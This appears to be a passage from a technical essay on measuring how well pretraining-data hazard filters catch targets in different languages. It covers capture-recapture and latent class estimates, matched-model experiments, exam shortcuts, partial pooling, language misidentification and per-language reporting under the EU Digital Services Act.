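When the plain formula gave an estimate of 5% missed, the searches had missed about 16% of the relevant papers. Part of this gap may come from the stopping rule, which checked the estimate after every ten papers and ended the search the first time it was low enough. The search therefore tended to stop when the estimate happened to be too low. A developer who makes only one estimate would avoid that error. But a hazard filter is harder in other ways, because relevant papers typically made up 1.5% to 3% of these collections and one of the five detectors searched at random.

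The upper limit is clearly the better figure to report, although it too was wrong in at least 30% of runs.

Lu and Li also knew the true totals, but they were estimating the size of whole text collections. After they corrected for the tendency of searches to favour long documents, their average estimates from 100 queries ranged from 18% too low to 14% too high across six collections. An earlier correction, tested on the same collections, gave estimates from 41% too low to 135% too high, so a correction that suits one collection may fail badly on another.

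*Accuracy of Capture-Recapture Estimates of Prevalence* (Hook, Hsia and Regal, 2012) compared several capture-recapture methods on 21 published epidemiological datasets, each with three lists of patients and a known total. The model that allowed for dependence between every pair of lists was notably more accurate than the methods in common use, but its upper limits were very often too large to be useful. With limits that large, a developer would have a believable estimate of a filter's recall but almost no guarantee about how low the recall could be.

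There seems to be no published test of overlap estimates against a known total in legal document review. Software engineers have tested such estimates by putting known defects back into documents and asking professionals to find them. A developer could similarly plant a known number of target documents, but if these were translations, the test would show only how well the method works on translations.

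### Latent class models

All of these methods need people to confirm the flagged documents. Latent class models are designed to work without any reference labels. They treat each document's true label as hidden ("latent") and estimate the detectors' most likely error rates from the pattern of agreement between them.

Hui and Walter published a version for medical tests in 1980. The researcher gives two tests to everyone in two populations and counts four outcomes in each: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The chance that both are positive is:

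s₁ × s₂ × p + f₁ × f₂ × (1 − p)

Here p is the prevalence, s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests, and f₁ and f₂ are their false-positive rates. The other three outcomes have similar formulas. A harmless example uses 10,000 pages from farming forums and 10,000 from general forums, with two detectors for beekeeping:

| | Farming forums | General forums |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the page | 1,444 | 149 |
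| Only the first flags it | 756 | 521 |
| Only the second flags it | 236 | 109 |
| Neither flags it | 7,564 | 9,221 |

If both detectors are better than chance, only one set of values fits these counts, and it can be found without anyone reading a page. Beekeeping makes up 20% of the farming pages and 2% of the general ones. The first detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

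Two detectors on one population would not be enough. Their four counts add up to a known total, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates). A second population adds three independent counts and only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the totals to six independent counts and six unknowns. Three detectors on one population also work, with seven independent counts and seven unknowns.

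*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind this. The two populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests' errors must be independent given the true status. The second assumption rules out the most obvious pairs of populations for a hazard filter. Theses and ordinary web pages differ in prevalence, but the filter in the earlier example caught 95% of targets in rich sources and 74% elsewhere. Its error rates would probably differ even more between two languages.

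Dawid and Skene's 1979 model extends the idea to any number of annotators and categories. It usually starts from a rough guess at each label, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each annotator departs from those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Two annotators on a single population are again too few without outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two language models in this way, starting from 400 human labels and building in an assumption that the models were usually right.

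When detectors share mistakes, these models give biased estimates, as the simpler methods do. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests often work in similar ways, or all do better on severe cases, and that ignoring this biases the estimated error rates and prevalence. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) partly addresses the problem by sorting classifiers into related groups and assuming independence only between groups. With this method, five detectors trained on the same English labels might count as little more than one.

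Collecting more documents doesn't fix the estimate if the model is wrong. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining language-model judges, considers what happens when quality varies continuously but Dawid and Skene's model assumes separate classes. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the best-fitting version of the wrong model. The same could happen when estimating missed hazards, since hazard may also be a matter of degree.

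When targets are very rare, the hidden class in a latent class model may not be the one the developer cares about. In the running example, the filter removes 49,200 harmless documents along with its 800 targets. Suppose the second detector flags 50,000 harmless documents along with its 500 targets. If their false alarms were independent, they would share about 246 of them. But both are likely to flag ordinary biology, so they might share 24,600 false alarms, compared with 400 targets. A model fitted to these agreements would probably identify "biology pages" as the hidden class. Applying the Lincoln–Petersen formula to the unconfirmed flags would give a total of about 101,000 "targets" instead of 1,000. Confirming the flagged documents prevents this mistake, but it requires qualified readers, and latent class models were supposed to remove the need for them.

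## What a trained model's knowledge reveals about its filter

A developer can also train a model on the filtered data, question it in each language, and infer from its answers what the filter missed, without judging any documents. This tests what the developer ultimately cares about. It can expose failures that a classifier's score doesn't show, as when Chen and colleagues' best-scoring classifier cancelled the effect of filtering. But the answers measure the consequences of the misses, which are only loosely related to recall.

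### Why knowledge is a poor measure of recall

As with the beekeeping leaflets, a thousand missed copies of one short text may teach a model less than one missed handbook. Repetition matters too, but with diminishing returns. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as what a fictitious company sells, to training data. In models trained on a single language, accuracy on questions about these facts started near chance and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

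Suppose accuracy is 25% after one exposure and rises by 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase in exposures. Suppose also that the filter's recall is 90% for both facts.

| Documents stating the fact | Documents the filter misses | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 25% |

The model still learns most of what it would have learned about the common fact, and nothing about the rare one.

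Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a way to convert a model's knowledge into an equivalent amount of training text. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. They added different amounts of Spanish to the English stories, trained a model on each mix, and plotted how well each model predicted Spanish text against the number of Spanish tokens in its training data.

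A developer could draw such a curve for a harmless proxy subject, but it would apply only to models trained the same way. Shilov and colleagues also tested a training method that steers unwanted knowledge into a part of the model that developers can later delete. After the deletion, a model that had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The curve also assumes that a model learns as much per token from missed text as from the text used to draw the curve. That is doubtful for a hazard filter, which may mostly miss unusual documents.

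### Answers that rest on another language

A model may answer a question in Arabic using something it learned from English. Gaber and colleagues measured this by varying how often each invented fact appeared in each of two languages. In a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact once in the other language was worth 0.9% of seeing it once in the language of the question. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a larger, 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model.

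These low figures mean that questions in English would reveal little about missed Arabic documents. But enough English text can still affect Arabic answers. At 5.9%, 1,000 English documents about a fact have about the same effect on those answers as 59 Arabic ones. If the filter missed 1,000 documents in English and 10 in Arabic, most of the knowledge in the model's Arabic answers might come from the English documents.

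No single correction will remove this effect. Gaber and colleagues traced much of the barrier to the languages' different tokens, so knowledge may transfer more easily between related languages that share many words. The type of fact also matters. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) describes a small model, trained on synthetic languages, that answered questions about years perfectly both within and across languages, but answered questions about cities perfectly only within a single language.

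### Matched models

The cleanest way to isolate one language's effect is to train two models that differ only in that language's suspect documents. For Maltese, the developer trains one model on the ordinary filtered data. For the other, the developer also removes every Maltese document that a very broad screen flags and replaces these with the same amount of other Maltese text. The English data, document order and random starting values stay the same, so if the first model does better on questions in Maltese, the suspect documents must have taught it something.

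If the two models do equally well, the suspect documents added no measurable knowledge. But hazardous documents that both the filter and the screen missed remain in both training sets, so the comparison can't detect them.

No one seems to have published this experiment for a hazard filter. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, using harmless facts such as where Albert Einstein died. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones. They repeated the process with different sentences removed from the Persian text.

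| Sentences removed | Share of Persian text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |

Removing a random 8% of the text did no harm, so the drop to 32.4% must come from losing the facts. Removing only the sentences that named both subject and answer caused less than half of that drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the remaining facts from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. A hazard filter that removed only explicit statements might likewise leave enough text for a model to learn the hazardous information.

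Some of the model's remaining 32.4% accuracy in Persian probably came from English text. After the Persian sentences about the subjects were removed, the model answered correctly in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, but on only 24.4% of the others. A developer who saw only the 32.4% figure might have attributed it to Persian documents that the filter missed. The experiment covered only one language, with one small model trained per condition.

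### What the comparison costs and what it can detect

Researchers have retrained models after much smaller removals. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), they removed the 0.13% of entries in a web collection that shared 13 consecutive words with test questions, trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch, and compared it with a training run that used the same random seed.

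Larger models are expensive to train. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,632 GPU hours, or five days on 128 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues paid for all their pretraining runs with a computing contract worth 476,000 dollars. At a hypothetical price of two dollars per GPU hour, one run costs about 31,000 dollars. Results vary by chance from run to run, so suppose the developer trains three models of each version. The three ordinary filtered models can serve as the comparison for every language, but 20 languages would still take 63 runs and cost about 2 million dollars. Adding each language to an existing model, as Oji and colleagues did, would be cheaper, but text added late in training may affect a model differently.

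Even then, the test may not be sensitive enough. If the developer uses 868 questions and only one of the two models is right on a fifth of them, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 percentage points, before allowing for variation between runs. In *Deep Ignorance*, the entire English filter lowered accuracy on 868 such questions by only about 9 points, from 43.2% to roughly 34%. The misses in one language would have to restore nearly half of the lost accuracy before the developer could expect to notice them.

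In the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and their weak filter 4.96%, yet the resulting models scored 34.7% and 33.9% on the exam. The extra documents the strong filter removed may have contained few targets, or the exam may not have detected the knowledge they added.

### How much small errors matter

Whether a developer needs a precise recall estimate depends on how much damage a few extra misses do. The experiment in which Rathi and Radford corrupted their medical classifier's decisions gives some idea. They flipped the decisions at random, token by token, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The unaltered classifier was wrong on 11% of tokens, so with a share r of its decisions flipped:

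error rate = 0.11 × (1 − r) + 0.89 × r

Rathi and Radford measured a filter's strength by how much less computing power an unfiltered model needs to match the filtered model's performance on medical text. Flipping 5% of the filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first added errors weakened the filter sharply, and further errors had less and less effect.

The medical tokens that got through the filter are the likelier cause, since losing some non-medical text wouldn't teach a model medicine. Shilov and colleagues varied only how much their filter missed and saw a similar pattern. The model's knowledge of Spanish returned quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. Their collection had about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter with 99% recall would still let through about 7.2 million.

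These results suggest that measuring recall precisely is most valuable for good filters. A filter with 95% recall misses five times as much as one with 99%, while a filter with 56% recall misses only about a tenth more than one with 60%. But high recall also takes the most labels to confirm.

Random flips are still an imperfect model of real misses, because they let through a little of every medical topic, whereas a real filter might miss one topic entirely. Model size could also matter. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. In that case, the absolute number of misses would matter more than recall.

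A developer who can't estimate recall precisely can lower the filter's threshold instead. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can suppress a subject well if it removes enough text and the model is large enough. More aggressive filtering also made their models worse at everything else, and that decline may be hard to accept in a language with little training text.

### Questions that models can answer without reading them

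Exam scores can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models the four answer options for each of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions, but not the questions. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. All three were right on 405 questions (31.81% of the exam), compared with about 20 if each had guessed independently at random. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

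O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own models separately on these shortcut questions and on the other 868.

| Model | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | 39.9% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | 41.2% |

The strong filter looks slightly better on the full exam and slightly worse without the shortcut questions. Scores of about 34% on the 868 questions don't prove that the filters missed anything, because the best of the three guessing models got about a third of those questions right without seeing them. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the options from the prompt and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, the strong-filter model scored 24.4%, which is about chance.

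The choice of wrong answers can affect a model's exam score as much as a filter does. When Oji and colleagues replaced their plausible wrong answers with random ones, the score of the model that had seen no Persian sentences about the subjects rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. Translating an exam can also change which option is longest or sounds most natural, so scores may differ between languages even if the model's knowledge is the same.

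### Ignorance or weak language ability

A model may also fail a test because its command of the language is poor. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave an open-weight Llama model 100 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A quarter of them asked for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so these requests would have made it look safer in Yoruba, and Gaikwad excluded them. On the other 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages. These counts come from small samples labelled by another model, but the problem with the lyrics doesn't depend on them.

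A low score on factual questions is also poor evidence of a good filter when the model is weak in the language. Before its Persian training, Oji and colleagues' English model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly in English and 26.0% in Persian. Nobody had filtered any facts out of its data, yet it scored lower in Persian than the model trained on Persian text with every sentence about the questions' subjects removed.

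O'Brien and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for their English results, that filtering had left the models unfamiliar with multiple-choice exams. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about 2 points, and the gap between them remained.

To check for weak language ability, a developer can add questions on a subject that the filter leaves alone, such as farming. If a model scores 27% on the hazard questions in Maltese and 30% on farming, it can hardly answer anything in Maltese, and the test can't show whether the filter worked. If it instead scores 65% on farming, the model specifically lacks knowledge of the hazard. The filter may have caused that gap, or Maltese may have had too few hazardous documents to teach the model anything. A matched model trained on unfiltered data for a harmless proxy subject would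 help to separate these explanations.

The developer can also use invented facts, as Gaber and colleagues did, to measure how many missed documents the test could fail to detect. Before training, the developer adds made-up facts about beekeeping to the Maltese data, with each fact appearing in 20, 100 or 1,000 documents. If the trained model can't answer questions about the facts that appeared in 100 documents, its failure on the hazard questions doesn't rule out that the filter missed 100 documents about each hazardous fact.

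## Estimates for many languages and for the whole corpus

If establishing 80% recall in one language takes 149,000 labels, doing so in a hundred languages of that size would take 14.9 million, or about 250,000 hours of reading. Developers are unlikely to pay for that, so most languages will get either a rough estimate that relies on other languages or no estimate at all.

If a hundred separate estimates each come with a 95% interval, about five of the intervals will not contain the true recall, and nobody will know which ones.

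### What an average hides

In this invented collection, the filter works well in English and badly in Maltese.

| Language | Documents | Targets | Removed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 million | 40,000 | 38,600 | 1,400 | 96.5% |
| German | 50 million | 8,000 | 7,440 | 560 | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 50 million | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Maltese | 1 million | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

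Over the whole collection, the filter removed 46,780 of 49,100 targets, or 95%. If it had missed every Maltese target, the overall figure would still round to 95%.

The developer can also average the four recall figures in other ways, which answer different questions.

| Weight given to each language | Average recall | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Its number of targets | 95% | What share of all targets did the filter remove? |
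| Its number of documents | 93% | How high is recall, on average, in the language of a random document? |
| The same for every language | 75% | How high is recall in an average language? |

Weighting each language's recall by its number of documents gives the overall recall if targets are equally common in every language, but here they are five times as common in English as in Vietnamese. The method is convenient because the pipeline already records document counts, while the number of targets is unknown.

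Weighting languages equally can also mislead. More than half of the missed documents are in English, and raising English recall by one percentage point would remove another 400 targets, four times as many as Maltese has. A developer who wants to reduce the total amount of hazardous text should probably improve the English filter first. But Gaber and colleagues found that a model's answers in one language drew only slightly on documents in another, so anyone concerned with what the model can explain in Maltese needs the Maltese figure.

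Developers also often repeat text from small languages during training. If they train on the Maltese data four times and on everything else once, the 60 Maltese misses count as 240.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the developer has test documents in several languages, but only a handful in some of them. Estimating each language separately gives unreliable results for the small ones, and using one figure for all of them ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each language's estimate towards the average of similar languages, and moves it further when the language has less data:

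estimated recall = (targets caught + k × group average) ÷ (targets tested + k)

Here k is the weight given to the group average, measured in test documents. The developer estimates k from the well-tested languages. If results differ a lot among those languages, k is small and each language's estimate stays close to its own result. In this invented example, the group average is 80% and k is 20.

| Language | Targets tested | Caught | Recall from its own tests | Partly pooled estimate |
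|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 500 | 430 | 86% | 86% |
| Galician | 10 | 10 | 100% | 87% |
| Basque | 10 | 4 | 40% | 67% |
| Aragonese | 0 | – | – | 80% |

The estimate for Spanish hardly changes. The estimate for Galician falls to a more believable level, since ten out of ten was probably partly luck. Averaged over many languages, estimates like these are usually closer to the truth than estimates made separately for each language.

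Pooled estimates can still be badly wrong for an unusual language. Suppose true recall is 40% in Basque, which is unrelated to the other three languages. The pooled estimate is then 27 points too high, and its 95% interval, about 49% to 82%, excludes the true value. The ten Basque tests alone give an interval of 17% to 69%, which includes it. The pooled interval is narrower because it relies on the assumption that Basque is a typical member of the group. That assumption has less influence with more data. If the filter caught 40 of 100 Basque tests, the pooled estimate would be 47%.

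Choosing the group also takes judgment. Maltese is related to Arabic, uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed many words from Italian, so developers could reasonably put it in quite different groups.

One way to check the pooled estimates is to hide the results for a well-tested language, predict them from the rest of the group, and compare. If one prediction in ten is far off, similar errors are likely among the untested languages. The check may understate those errors, because well-tested languages tend to have more text and better software. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates at least lets readers see that the Basque figure is based on ten documents.

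### One sensitivity for every language except English

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They needed each detector's sensitivity to correct for the AI-generated pages it missed, and they had to use a single figure for all non-English languages.

Their labelled AI texts covered some languages, including Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, but not French, Dutch, Japanese or Spanish. The validation data included none of the languages used in 55.5% of the non-English pages. They therefore pooled all the non-English test texts and estimated their main detector's sensitivity at 0.363, about half its figure for English. They warn that this estimate "should not be interpreted as representative of any individual language".

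A commercial detector caught 70.8% of the same non-English texts, so the main detector missed much AI writing that was detectable.

A pooled figure like this could greatly distort a filter audit. Suppose a model annotator flags possible misses in one language and an expert confirms 36 of them. Dividing 36 by the pooled figure of 0.363 gives an estimate of about 99 misses in total. The total would be about 51 if the annotator's true sensitivity in that language were 0.70, and 240 if it were 0.15.

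Visokay and colleagues' statistical model pools partially across other features, such as a page's length and how many important sites link to its domain. But it puts all pages without English into one group, so it can't detect a difference between, say, Tamil and Polish. It estimates that 15.4% to 18.4% of those pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. That narrow range is for the whole group, and the share for any one language could be far outside it.

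False alarms were much easier to measure. There was almost no AI-generated text on the web before 2022, so the researchers could treat nearly every flag on an older page as a mistake. This method doesn't work for hazard filters, because we know of no period when the web was free of hazardous documents.

### Predicting recall from translation quality

A developer with no test documents in a language might look for something easier to measure that predicts recall. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that translates well into a language also does well on other tasks in it. The study compared 14 models' translation scores with their results on nine benchmarks.

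For Phi-4, the model presented in most detail, the median correlation with the best translation measure was 0.91. Across all the translation measures, the median was lower for school mathematics (0.72) and lowest for INCLUDE (0.62), which tests knowledge in the settings where each language is used. Of these tests, INCLUDE is probably the closest to the problem of recognising native documents.

Predictions with these correlations can still be far from the true recall. Suppose recall varies between languages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the developer predicts 80% for an untested language. The true figure would usually be between 68% and 92% if the correlation is 0.91, and between 57% and 100% if it is 0.62.

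Some of the high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Issaka and colleagues note that a few are based on only three languages. With three languages, two unrelated measures would have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 about 29% of the time. The reading test with a correlation of 0.94 across 115 languages uses passages from the same collection as the translation test, so badly prepared passages in a language could lower both scores and raise the correlation.

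The study didn't test filters. Keyword lists and most small classifiers can't translate, so the developer would have to use another model's translation score. Recall also depends on the filter's threshold, which translation quality doesn't reflect. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation only as a "screening layer" that helps to decide where to test more carefully. Low scores can help the developer choose which languages to test first, but high scores don't justify skipping the others.

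### Pages labelled with the wrong language

All of these estimates depend on the developer knowing which language each page is in. Language identifiers often confuse closely related languages, such as Czech and Slovak. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for systematic faults in 26.5 million web documents labelled as Slovak in FineWeb2, a public collection. A native speaker then checked samples of what the agent found.

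One search found 44,251 documents that three other identifiers all labelled as Czech. The speaker checked a sample of 21 and judged 17 to be Czech, mixed or otherwise faulty. These documents make up only 0.17% of the collection, but targets are so rare that even a small share of mislabelled pages could matter.

In an invented example, Slovak has 100 targets, and the identifier labels 10 of them as Czech. Czech has 1,000 targets, and the identifier labels 30 of them as Slovak. Each language's filter catches 80% of targets in its own language and 30% of those in the other.

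| Pages counted as Slovak | Targets | Removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in Slovak and labelled Slovak | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Everything written in Slovak | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Everything labelled Slovak | 120 | 81 | 68% |

The 3% of Czech targets that are mislabelled as Slovak make up a quarter of all targets labelled Slovak. The filter's real recall on Slovak text is 75%, but measuring it requires finding the Slovak pages that are labelled Czech.

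Language identifiers are more reliable when they agree. On 36 difficult Slovak sentences, the three identifiers were individually right 22%, 67% and 69% of the time. When all three labelled a sentence Czech, they were correct in 256 of 257 cases. That count excludes sentences that are equally valid in Czech and Slovak, as some short texts are, because they have no single correct label. All three identifiers labelled 28.5% of those sentences Czech.

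Junk pages also change the denominator, by inflating a language's document count. Šuppa and colleagues found 1.4 million documents from one machine-generated content farm, which made up 5.3% of the Slovak collection and 38.7% of the pages from one 2023 crawl. Spam like this doesn't affect recall, but it makes targets look rarer and gives the language too much influence on an average weighted by document count.

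Visokay and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the pages they studied combine English with another language. They sent these pages to the English detectors. On older pages, their main detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of the bilingual ones as AI-generated, compared with 4.5% of the English-only ones. They had no data on how many AI-generated bilingual pages it missed.

A hazard filter can fail in the same way if the pipeline chooses one language per page. For example, the pipeline might send a page with an English menu and a long Hindi article to the English filter. Identifying the language of each passage and running every matching filter is safer, although it will remove more harmless text. Pages with no identified language need a filter too.

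### Where to spend the labels

The best way to divide a limited number of labels depends on which estimate the developer wants. The table shows 10,000 labels divided among the four languages from the earlier example.

| Language | In proportion to documents | By square root, with a minimum of 700 | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,984 | 5,448 | 2,500 |
| German | 998 | 1,926 | 2,500 |
| Vietnamese | 998 | 1,926 | 2,500 |
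| Maltese | 20 | 700 | 2,500 |

Shares proportional to document counts suit an overall estimate but leave Maltese with almost nothing. Equal shares make languages easier to compare but make the overall estimate worse. The middle column follows Visokay and colleagues, who chose websites by giving each group of sites a share proportional to the square root of its size, with a minimum of 700 so that every group remained usable.

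Corpus size is only a rough guide to where the misses are. A language with 50 million shopping pages may contain fewer targets than one with 10 million pages and several technical universities. Counting theses, patents and pages about ordinary biology would give a better idea. The developer can then multiply the likely number of targets by the range of plausible recall:

| Language | Likely targets | Plausible recall | Uncertainty in the number of misses |
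|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40,000 | 96% to 97% | 400 |
| German | 8,000 | 90% to 95% | 400 |
| Vietnamese | 1,000 | 40% to 90% | 500 |
| Maltese | 100 | 20% to 90% | 70 |

On these figures, Vietnamese should come first even though it has far fewer targets than English or German. Maltese comes last, so a developer who wants some evidence for every language still needs to set a minimum for each one.

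That minimum should be used for translated targets or pages about a harmless proxy subject, because annotators would learn more from them than from random kept documents. Even if 700 random Maltese pages contained no misses, there could still be about 4,300 in the language, compared with the 40 targets the filter removed.

For safety tests of finished models, the Frontier Model Forum suggests dividing languages into three tiers. A developer could adapt them to filters like this:

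| Proposed tier for safety tests | Possible equivalent for a filter |
|---|---|
| Full capability for high-priority languages | Native documents, experts who read the language and a sample of kept documents |
| Basic capability for additional languages | Translated targets, fluent readers and a harmless proxy subject |
| A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages | Checks of language labels and a harmless proxy subject, with hazard recall listed as not measured |

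The Forum's criteria for choosing languages include the number of speakers, the variety of language families and scripts, and regional threats. They also include the availability of resources for the top tier, which would favour the languages where a filter is likely to work best.

The developer could learn about the rest by picking a few lower-tier languages at random and measuring them fully, but this gives limited reassurance. If there are 90 such languages and all 10 chosen at random have a recall of at least 60%, as many as 22 of the other 80 could still be below 60%, at 95% confidence.

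### Error rates by language under EU law

The closest legal precedent for reporting errors by language is the EU's Digital Services Act, although it covers content moderation, not training data. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report accuracy and error figures for their automated moderation separately for each official EU language. Checkstep, which sells moderation software, points out that this includes languages in which a platform has very little content, such as Maltese and Irish.

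Platforms now have to use a common machine-readable template for their transparency reports under the DSA. The first reports using it were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The largest platforms must report twice a year.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness in the first reports from all eight large platforms it checked. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Checkstep describes a May 2026 study of eight companies, apparently this one, in which only four met the language requirements and only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages.

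Full compliance still wouldn't reveal recall, because the Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that a preparatory draft of the template required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the final version as requiring "accuracy indicators". A platform could calculate its error rate from removals that users appealed, which would leave out everything its software missed. Wei and colleagues point out that four counts (correct and mistaken removals, and correct and mistaken decisions to keep) are enough to calculate any of the usual measures. Hazard-filter developers could copy the Act's breakdown by language and publish estimates of these counts instead of an undefined accuracy figure.

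### What to report for each language

A recall figure is hard to interpret without the definition of a target, the sample, the annotators and the interval. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends reporting safety results by language, and by dialect or script where relevant, along with how much the raters disagreed. An invented report on one filter might look like this, with the same written definition for every language:

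| Language | Sample | Annotators | Result | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 149,000 random kept documents | Two experts who read French | 3 misses found, recall about 80% | 58% to 95% |
| Maltese | 300 translated targets | Labels carried over from English | 213 caught, recall 71% on translations | 66% to 76%, for translations only |
| Icelandic | 5,000 random kept documents | One expert reading machine translations | No misses found | At least 8%, if the expert overlooked none |
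| Yoruba | None | None | Not measured | None |

The Icelandic row assumes that the filter removed 50 targets and kept a million documents. The evidence behind "no misses found" is much weaker than the evidence behind the French result, although the finding sounds better. The Maltese interval is the narrowest only because it doesn't account for the difference between translations and native pages.

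Icelandic and Yoruba also need different entries, because a blank or a zero could make an unmeasured language look clean. Šuppa and colleagues built this distinction into their software. The original FineWeb2 data lacked some of the information that five of their seven Slovak tests needed, so the software reported those five as unmeasurable instead of letting them pass with zero faults. They also give an interval for each fault rate, and acknowledge that only one native speaker labelled the 255 documents and that the share of faulty pages the tests catch is unknown.

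A test that was too weak to find anything can belong under "not measured" even though it ran. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) used a quiz to check whether models had memorised benchmark questions. Each model had to pick the original question from among altered versions written by another model. In some languages the altered versions were too similar to the original, so models scored near chance whether or not they had seen it. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the quiz may therefore underestimate memorisation in low-resource languages. In a filter audit, an annotator that can't recognise known targets in Icelandic would likewise report no misses.

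Any average should come with the number of languages it leaves out, since the unmeasured ones are probably worse. Each result also needs a date and a data version, because the web changes. The content farm in the Slovak collection made up 0.7% of the older documents but 15.9% of those in the eight newest crawls. When the developer corrects a report, the old version should stay available, as with Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), which lists the original from five weeks earlier.

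Publishing the full table has a drawback: it would show which languages the filter handles worst. The Frontier Model Forum favours openness about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive test items private. A developer could publish the methods and the number of languages measured, and give the results for each language to regulators and outside evaluators.
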